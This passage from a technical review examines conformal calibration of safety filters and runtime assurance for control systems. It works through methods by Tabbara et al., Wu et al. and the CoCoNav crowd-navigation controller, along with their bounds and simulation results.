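*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) sets the threshold before deployment and measures the error over a whole manoeuvre. For each calibration state, the method simulates the learned safe policy to the end and computes the margin $V^*_\theta(x)$ it achieves. The score is $\max\{0,V_\theta(x)-V^*_\theta(x)\}$. For a car on the wet road at 10 m/s and 15 metres from the obstacle, the learned value $V_\theta(x)$ is 5 metres, but the car stops with 2.5 metres to spare, so the score is 2.5 metres. A calibration on dry roads would miss this error, whereas ACoFi can at least respond to what happens during operation.

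The filter lets the nominal policy act if $V_\theta$ at the predicted next state exceeds the calibrated quantile. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the new threshold shifts the distribution of states away from the calibration data. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) concludes that, in general, using a filter's calibrated bound to change that filter requires fresh calibration or another bound.

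Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage: they freeze the complete filter and run it from $N$ random initial states. If $k$ runs fail, they describe the probability of a safe run by a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. Since that probability is a fixed number for a frozen filter, the distribution is best read as a statement of confidence. Its 5% quantile is a 95% lower confidence bound, the same one that Kushwaha and Biron's binomial test for complete episodes would give. With 2 failures in 50 runs, the mean is 94% and the bound is about 88%. Unlike ACoFi's theorem, this result concerns actual failures and whole runs, but it holds only for initial states and conditions like those in the test.

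In the experiments, a simulated car had to overtake one vehicle while avoiding another that was driving towards it. Tabbara and colleagues trained five value functions from different random starting weights and tested each filter in 50 runs:

| Filter | Calibrated quantile | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Member 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Member 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Member 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
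| Member 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Member 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Ensemble of all five | – | 4% |

The filters with the largest margins failed most often. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to early switching, which made the safe policy take over in situations that were rare in its training. A large quantile also means that the safe policy achieves much less than its value function predicts, so these filters may have failed most often because they had the worst safe policies.

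The ensemble switches only when all five lower bounds are zero or negative, and then follows the policy with the highest bound. It performed almost as well as its best member, which did not have to be identified in advance. However, choosing the highest bound favours overestimates. If each bound has a 6% chance of being wrong, the chosen one could have up to a 30% chance of being wrong.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) also calibrates a filter's threshold, but on its decisions, using the danger scores of known unsafe actions. With 199 such actions and an error rate of 5%, the filter refuses any action that scores at or above the tenth-lowest of these scores. If a new unsafe action is exchangeable with the 199, the filter accepts it with a probability of at most 5%. Unlike ACoFi's bound on a long-run average, this bound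 applies to each decision.

The drawback is that the filter also refuses safe actions that the network confuses with unsafe ones. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of training the network in a navigation task. A separate image encoder trained only on safety labels was best at distinguishing safe from unsafe actions, so its filter refused the fewest safe actions and allowed the most goals to be reached.

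Whether to calibrate before or during operation depends on how stable conditions are. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) analyses a closely related update that adjusts the threshold directly. If the data are independent and their distribution never changes, the coverage of split conformal prediction settles near its target, with an expected deviation of at most about half a percentage point after 10,000 examples. With a constant step size, the adaptive threshold moves after every observation, so its coverage keeps fluctuating no matter how much data arrives.

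Gui and colleagues prove that an algorithm can protect against arbitrary data without worsening the rate of error on stable data. The algorithm uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the long-run miss rate is about to leave a permitted band. The result holds if the band narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. Gibbs and Candès's bound narrows in proportion to $1/T$, which is strict enough to make the fluctuations unavoidable.

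### Weighting misses by their severity

The standard update responds identically to every miss, whether the machine stays well within its limits or leaves them by a wide margin. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, make the response depend on the damage. Their controller predicts the safety margin $h$ of the next state and requires the prediction to be at least as large as the conformal quantile of its past errors. If a violation occurs, it has a cost $c_t$ between 0 and 1 according to its size. The update becomes

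$$
\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-L_t),\qquad L_t=\text{err}_t\,(1+\beta c_t).
$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives the standard rule. For $\alpha=0.1$, $\gamma=0.01$ and $\beta=100$, a miss without a violation lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which takes nine hits to offset. A miss with a violation of cost 0.1 lowers it by 0.109, which takes 109 hits.

The same summation as before shows that the average of $L_t$ tends to $\alpha$. Every violation is also a miss, because the controller chooses only inputs whose predicted margin exceeds the quantile. The long-run share of violations is therefore at most $\alpha$, and their average cost is at most $\alpha/\beta$.

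This argument holds only if the controller finds such an input at every step. When $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the quantile jumps to the largest possible error, and near the edge of the safe set there may be no input that meets such a strict constraint. Wu and colleagues assume that a recovery action such as emergency braking always meets it. ACoFi can always switch to its safe policy, but there is no guarantee that switching helps.

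Wu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems whose dynamics changed over time and whose tasks rewarded leaving the safe set. The table shows results for MountainCar, a car in a valley, over 10,000 steps with $\beta=100$. Lower numbers are better for every metric, including the task objective.

| Target α | Violations, standard | Violations, cost-aware | Average cost × 1,000, standard | Average cost × 1,000, cost-aware | Task objective × 1,000, standard | Task objective × 1,000, cost-aware |
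|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.4% | 4.9% | 20.8 | 4.1 | −2.17 | −2.02 |
| 0.3 | 14.7% | 3.3% | 12.6 | 2.4 | −2.12 | −1.92 |
| 0.1 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 3.8 | 0.8 | −2.06 | −1.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.2 | 0.07 | −1.94 | −1.88 |

At every target, the cost-aware rule had far fewer violations and a somewhat worse task result. Its average cost was close to the theoretical limit $\alpha/\beta$ (5 in the first row and 1 in the third, in the table's units), so the cost limit restrained the controller much more than the frequency limit did.

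However, comparing the two rules at the same $\alpha$ favours the cost-aware rule, because its severity term makes it more cautious. The standard rule with $\alpha=0.01$ did better on all three measures than the cost-aware rule with $\alpha=0.1$. These are single runs, but they suggest that lowering $\alpha$ in the standard rule can achieve much the same effect as adding the severity term on this task.

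The severity term may matter more for how quickly a system recovers. In an illustrated run of a Van der Pol oscillator with $\alpha=0.5$, a change in the dynamics pushed the system out of its safe set under both rules. It returned after one violation with the cost-aware rule, but had ten violations over the same period with the standard rule.

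## Soft planning followed by conformal verification in a crowd

When a robot adjusts its conformal radii during operation, they may become too large to plan around. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) simulated a drone dodging a frisbee. They used adaptive conformal inference (ACI) to set the radii around the frisbee's forecast positions. The planner treated these radii as hard constraints and found a solution in only 81% to 84% of runs. In those runs, the drone avoided the frisbee at least 99% of the time. The safety theorem assumes a solution at every step, and they suggest backup controllers for the steps that have none.

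*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for robots in crowds that combines soft constraints with conformal prediction. Its plans may enter the conformal regions, with a penalty, but a separate check then applies the same radii to the finished plan as hard constraints. If the plan fails, the controller checks a few prepared manoeuvres and brakes if none of them passes.

### One pass through the loop

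A neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians forecasts each person's next 12 positions from the last eight. Each number of steps ahead, $\tau$, has its own radius $q^\tau$. When new positions arrive, the controller compares them with the forecasts it made one to 12 steps earlier. The score combines the errors of all pedestrians:

$$
s^\tau=\sqrt{\sum_j \lVert y_j-\hat y_j^{\,\tau}\rVert^2}.
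$$

No single error can exceed this sum, so one radius covers everyone, but the radius grows with the crowd. If 12 forecasts are each wrong by 10 centimetres, the score is 35 centimetres. Lindemann and colleagues used the largest single error as their score, which would be 10 centimetres here and would support the same safety argument.

After updating the radii, the controller solves

$$
\min_{u}\ J_{\text{track}}+\sum_{\tau=1}^{12}\sum_j \psi\bigl(c_j^\tau-q^\tau\bigr)
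$$

subject only to the robot's dynamics and input limits. The term $J_{\text{track}}$ rewards following the route. The clearance $c_j^\tau$ is the distance between the robot's planned position and the pedestrian's forecast position, minus the radii of their bodies (0.35 and 0.25 metres). The smooth penalty $\psi$ grows as the clearance shrinks relative to the conformal radius.

The resulting plan passes the check only if

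$$
c_j^\tau\ \ge\ q^\tau+d_{\text{safe}}+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every step } \tau \text{ and every tracked pedestrian } j,
$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the required clearance and $\varepsilon$ a small reserve. If it fails, the controller applies the same test to a library of manoeuvres, such as slowing down or braking in a straight line or a turn. From those that pass, it chooses the one with the largest safety margin, after subtracting a cost for speed and smoothness. If none passes, it brakes within its acceleration limit and records the step as uncertified unless the braking trajectory itself passes. The robot applies the first input of whichever trajectory it has chosen and then repeats the procedure.

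### Why the soft plan needs a separate check

As in the PCBF's slack problem, every admissible input sequence is feasible, however large the radii are. But the solution may pass too close to a pedestrian, so the controller checks it for safety. The check needs no solver. With 12 pedestrians and 12 steps, it consists of 144 comparisons.

Suppose a plan takes the robot 1.1 metres from a pedestrian's forecast position, measured between centres, which leaves a clearance of 0.5 metres. If $d_{\text{safe}}+\varepsilon$ is 0.15 metres and the conformal radius is 0.3 metres, the plan needs 0.45 metres of clearance and passes the check. With a conformal radius of 0.4 metres, it needs 0.55 metres and fails. A planner with hard constraints would then have to find another route or report that none exists. The soft planner may return the same plan with a higher penalty, but the check rejects it. The robot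 can slow down instead if that manoeuvre passes the check.

The check can fail even when a safe plan exists. Because $\psi$ is smooth, the planner may trade some clearance for faster progress, much as the quadratic penalties in one-step filters allowed unnecessary slack. The penalty also leaves out $d_{\text{safe}}$ and $\varepsilon$, so the planner aims for less clearance than the check requires. If a route that meets every condition exists but the planner did not choose it and the library does not contain it, the robot brakes unnecessarily.

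A successful check at one step also does not guarantee a successful check at the next. The plan does not have to end in a terminal set, and new forecasts or larger radii can invalidate its remaining steps. CoCoNav therefore has neither recursive feasibility in the sense of a PSF nor an equivalent of the PCBF's guaranteed recovery.

### The proportional-integral update

The radii follow an update rule from Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms of a standard industrial controller. CoCoNav uses the first two. For forecasts one step ahead, let $e_k$ be 1 if the score at time $k$ exceeds its radius and 0 otherwise. With target miss rate $\delta$, the excess number of misses is $G_k=\sum_{i\le k}(e_i-\delta)$, and the update is

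$$
\begin{aligned}
P_{k+1}&=P_k+\eta\,(e_k-\delta),\\
q_{k+1}&=P_{k+1}+K\tan\!\left(\frac{G_{k-1}\log(k+1)}{C\,(k+1)}\right).
\end{aligned}
$$

If the result is negative, the controller uses a radius of zero. For longer forecasts, it compares each score with the radius it issued with that forecast.

The proportional term $P$ responds to the latest outcome. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\eta=0.1$ metres, a miss raises the radius by 9.5 centimetres and a hit lowers it by 0.5 centimetres. This rule changes the radius directly, whereas ACI changes it through an error rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested ACI and the full PID method on electricity demand with a neural network forecaster. At least a tenth of ACI's intervals were infinite. The full PID method had almost the same coverage, and 95% of its intervals were no wider than 0.249 on a scale where demand ran from 0 to 1.

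The integral term responds to misses accumulated over the whole run. The constant $K$ sets its scale, and the saturation constant $C$ determines how many excess misses make the radius infinite. With $K=1$ metre and $C=0.544$, 20 excess misses after 1,000 steps add 26 centimetres to the radius, and 80 add 1.6 metres. At about 124, the argument of the tangent reaches $\pi/2$ and the radius becomes infinite. The proportional-integral rule therefore also produces infinite radii, but only after many more excess misses than under ACI.

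### From missed forecasts to violations

Let $V_k$ be 1 if the robot is closer than $d_{\text{safe}}$ to any pedestrian at time $k$. Let $B_k$ be 1 if the perception system has missed a relevant pedestrian, and $N_k$ be 1 if the controller found no certified action. Guo and colleagues prove that

$$
\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}V_{k+1}\ \le\ \delta+r_T+\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\bigl(B_{k+1}+N_k\bigr).
$$

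The first part of the proof limits the number of forecast misses. Once the excess reaches

$$
a_k=\frac{\pi C}{2}\,\frac{k+1}{\log(k+1)},
$$

the radius becomes infinite and the next score must be a hit, whatever the pedestrians do. The integral term uses an excess that is one step old, so $G$ can overshoot this limit by up to two before the infinite radius takes effect. Allowing one more miss for the start of the run, the excess after $T$ steps is at most the largest $a_k$ so far plus three. Dividing by $T$ gives, for $T\ge4$,

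$$
r_T=\frac{\pi C}{2\log T}+\frac3T .
$$

The second part shows that a violation requires at least one of three failures. If the controller executes a certified action, tracks every relevant pedestrian and uses a radius at least as large as the score, the triangle inequality guarantees a true clearance of at least $d_{\text{safe}}+\varepsilon$, as it did for the planners with hard conformal constraints. So $V_{k+1}\le e_{k+1}+B_{k+1}+N_k$ at every step, and averaging over time gives the theorem.

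This argument assumes that the robot reaches its planned position exactly and measures pedestrians' positions correctly. The reserve $\varepsilon$ can absorb small errors, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration does not account for perception and state-estimation noise. The bound also covers only pedestrians, not walls or other static obstacles.

The theorem uses only the one-step-ahead radii. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, prove coverage bounds for a related method at every forecast length, accounting for the delay before each error becomes known. Their bounds apply to each length separately, so they would not guarantee that a complete 12-step path stays inside its regions.

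### A bound that tightens very slowly

With $C=1$, $r_T$ is still 0.17 after 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes at ten steps per second. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the theorem allows violations in up to 22% of steps, even if the robot tracks every pedestrian and always finds a certified action. Reducing $r_T$ to 0.01 would take about $10^{68}$ steps.

Guo and colleagues do not report their values of $\delta$, $C$ or $K$, and say only that the implementation tunes its parameters adaptively. According to *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026), users often choose $C$ and $K$ heuristically for each dataset. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest setting $K$ to an assumed upper limit on the scores and, for a tolerance $\delta'$ at time $T$,

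$$
C=\frac2\pi\left(\lceil \delta'\log T\rceil-\frac1{\log T}\right).
$$

*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with $\delta'=0.01$ and obtains $C=0.544$ for 1,000 steps and 0.563 for 6,000. The table shows CoCoNav's bound with the rule's value for each run length. The last column gives the bound that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove for the proportional term alone, assuming errors of at most 1 metre and a fixed $\eta$ of 1 centimetre.

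| Steps T | CoCoNav's bound, C = 1 | CoCoNav's bound, C from the rule | Proportional term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.20 | No useful bound |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.097 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.067 | 0.0001 |

The rule does not achieve its stated tolerance of 0.01 because it rounds $\delta'\log T$ up to 1 for any realistic run length. It therefore permits an excess of about $1/\log T$.

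The slow convergence comes from a proof that allows errors of any size, but a pedestrian can move only a limited distance in one step. If no error exceeds $b$ and $\eta$ is fixed, the proportional term alone keeps the miss rate within $(b+\eta)/(\eta T)$ of its target. The integral term enlarges the radius further when there are too many misses, so a similar upper bound should hold for both terms together. CoCoNav can also scale $\eta$ with the recent range of scores, which this argument does not cover.

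Coverage is usually much better than the logarithmic bound guarantees. Liu and colleagues tested the full PID method on three kinds of simulated data, two of which had shifting distributions. With 6,000 observations and a 90% target, average coverage was between 89.9% and 90.0%, although the bound allows coverage as low as about 80%. The lowest coverage over any 500 consecutive observations averaged about 89%. None of these tests involved pedestrians, but they suggest that $r_T$ overstates the likely excess of misses.

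### Uncertified steps

The theorem counts every uncertified step as a possible violation, even though the robot may brake safely in many of these steps. It does not limit how many steps are uncertified. With $\delta=0.05$, $r_T=0.10$ and no missed pedestrians, the bound is 15% if every step has a certified action, 35% if a fifth of the steps are uncertified, and over 100% if all of them are.

Calibration can increase the number of steps at which no trajectory passes the check. When forecasts are poor, the update enlarges the radii until misses become rarer, but larger radii make the check harder to pass. In the extreme case, an infinite radius always counts as a hit in calibration, but no trajectory can pass while the robot is tracking a pedestrian, so the step adds one to $N$ and nothing to the misses.

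A designer therefore cannot fix the slow bound just by choosing a small $C$, which tightens one term of the theorem but may increase another. Reducing $r_T$ to 0.01 at 10,000 steps requires $C\approx0.057$. With that value, an excess of two misses after 100 steps makes the radius infinite, whereas with $C=1$ it takes an excess of 34.

Checking all 12 steps also makes $N$ larger than the proof requires. A control step counts as uncertified even if its braking trajectory fails only at the twelfth position, although the proof needs only the next position to be safe. Counting only the control steps in which the next position fails would give a tighter bound without changing the robot's behaviour. The robot should still check the whole trajectory during operation, because a robot that needs half a metre to stop has to react before its next position is unsafe.

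The robot can count uncertified steps as it drives, and its operator could tell from a high count that the guarantee has become weak. Estimating the frequency of $B$ requires recordings with independently verified pedestrian positions, because the robot cannot count pedestrians it never detected.

Avoiding unnecessarily large radii would also help. Unlike Shin and colleagues' score, CoCoNav's can enlarge the radii even when a pedestrian moves away from the robot.

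### Simulated crowds

Guo and colleagues tested CoCoNav in a 10-by-10-metre area where 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians walked towards the robot, across its path or in random directions. They ran each combination ten times. One of the three baselines, MPPI (model predictive path integral control), samples many trajectories and averages their inputs, giving more weight to trajectories with lower costs. A run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal in time, even if it collided on the way.

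| Crowd movement | Pedestrians | CoCoNav: success | CoCoNav: collisions | MPPI: success | MPPI: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Opposing | 8 | 90% | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Opposing | 12 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Crossing | 4 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Crossing | 8 | 80% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Crossing | 12 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Random | 4 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 10% |
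| Random | 8 | 100% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Random | 12 | 80% | 0% | 10% | 80% |

Over 90 runs, CoCoNav had 83 successes and 2 runs with collisions, compared with 47 and 26 for MPPI. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, though ten runs provide little evidence about any single setting. Even with no collisions in ten runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

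The other two baselines were ST-Planner, which replans a route through space and time, and ACP-MPC, the controller of Dixit and colleagues. With eight opposing or crossing pedestrians, ST-Planner collided in every run. ACP-MPC was too cautious. With eight opposing pedestrians, it took an average of 102 seconds, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never reached the goal in time.

Guo and colleagues count a collision when the robot's distance to a pedestrian falls below a threshold they do not state, so a "collision" in these results does not necessarily mean contact. All ten MPPI runs with 12 crossing pedestrians counted as collisions, with an average closest distance of 0.40 metres. None of the CoCoNav runs with eight crossing pedestrians did, with an average of 0.55 metres, so the threshold must lie between 0.40 and 0.55 metres. If distances are measured between centres, the robot and a pedestrian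 would touch at 0.6 metres according to the body radii the controller uses, so some contacts went uncounted. If distances are measured between surfaces, the count includes near misses.

Guo and colleagues do not report how often CoCoNav executed an uncertified action, used its library or failed to track a pedestrian, so readers cannot calculate the theorem's bound for these simulations. The low collision rates do show that the controller worked well in them.

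### What calibration and verification contribute

Further tests with eight pedestrians replaced individual parts of the controller. The first three rows compare calibration methods in a randomly moving crowd, and the last two vary the planner and omit the check.

| Controller | Success | Collisions | Mean closest distance | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACP-MPC | 20% | 10% | 0.60 m | 58.6 s |
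| Proportional term only | 100% | 20% | 0.58 m | 29.5 s |
| CoCoNav | 100% | 20% | 0.56 m | 28.8 s |
| High penalties, no check | Not reported | Not reported | 0.65 m | 46.8 s |
| Soft planning, no check | Not reported | Not reported | 0.52 m | 26.8 s |

Replacing ACI made the largest difference, because its radius repeatedly became infinite and left the planner without a solution. ACI might have done better with the cap that Dixit and colleagues recommend, which limits the radius to the furthest an obstacle can stray from its forecast in one step.

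The integral term had little effect on navigation. In a separate test with shifting forecast errors, it reduced the average gap between score and radius from 0.54 to 0.46 for forecasts 12 steps ahead. Six steps ahead, the gap rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23, and one step ahead it was practically unchanged. A smaller gap means the radius follows the errors more closely, but it doesn't necessarily cover them more often. The theorem still relies on the integral term's ability to make the radius infinite.

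The check increased the mean closest distance from 0.52 to 0.56 metres and the time to goal by about two seconds. Both changes are consistent with a useful check, but the standard deviations of the closest distance were 0.08 and 0.04 metres. If each controller had ten runs, as in the main experiment, the difference in distance could easily have arisen by chance. Without collision rates for the unchecked planner, there is no direct evidence that verification prevented collisions.

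The controller with high penalties was slower than CoCoNav, and its time to goal varied more, with a standard deviation of 13.9 seconds compared with 1.5 for CoCoNav. High penalties only approximate hard constraints, so this comparison does not show how often the problem would have been infeasible with hard constraints.

### On a four-legged robot

Guo and colleagues also ran CoCoNav on a four-legged robot with a camera and a laser scanner. One onboard computer detected and tracked pedestrians ten times per second, while another ran the forecasts and a planner that updated 50 times per second.

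The trial shows that the whole procedure can run in real time on a robot's onboard computers. Guo and colleagues do not report the trial's success rates, collision rates or numbers of uncertified steps. Those figures would be especially informative for a real robot, because tracking can fail and legs do not follow the planned path exactly.
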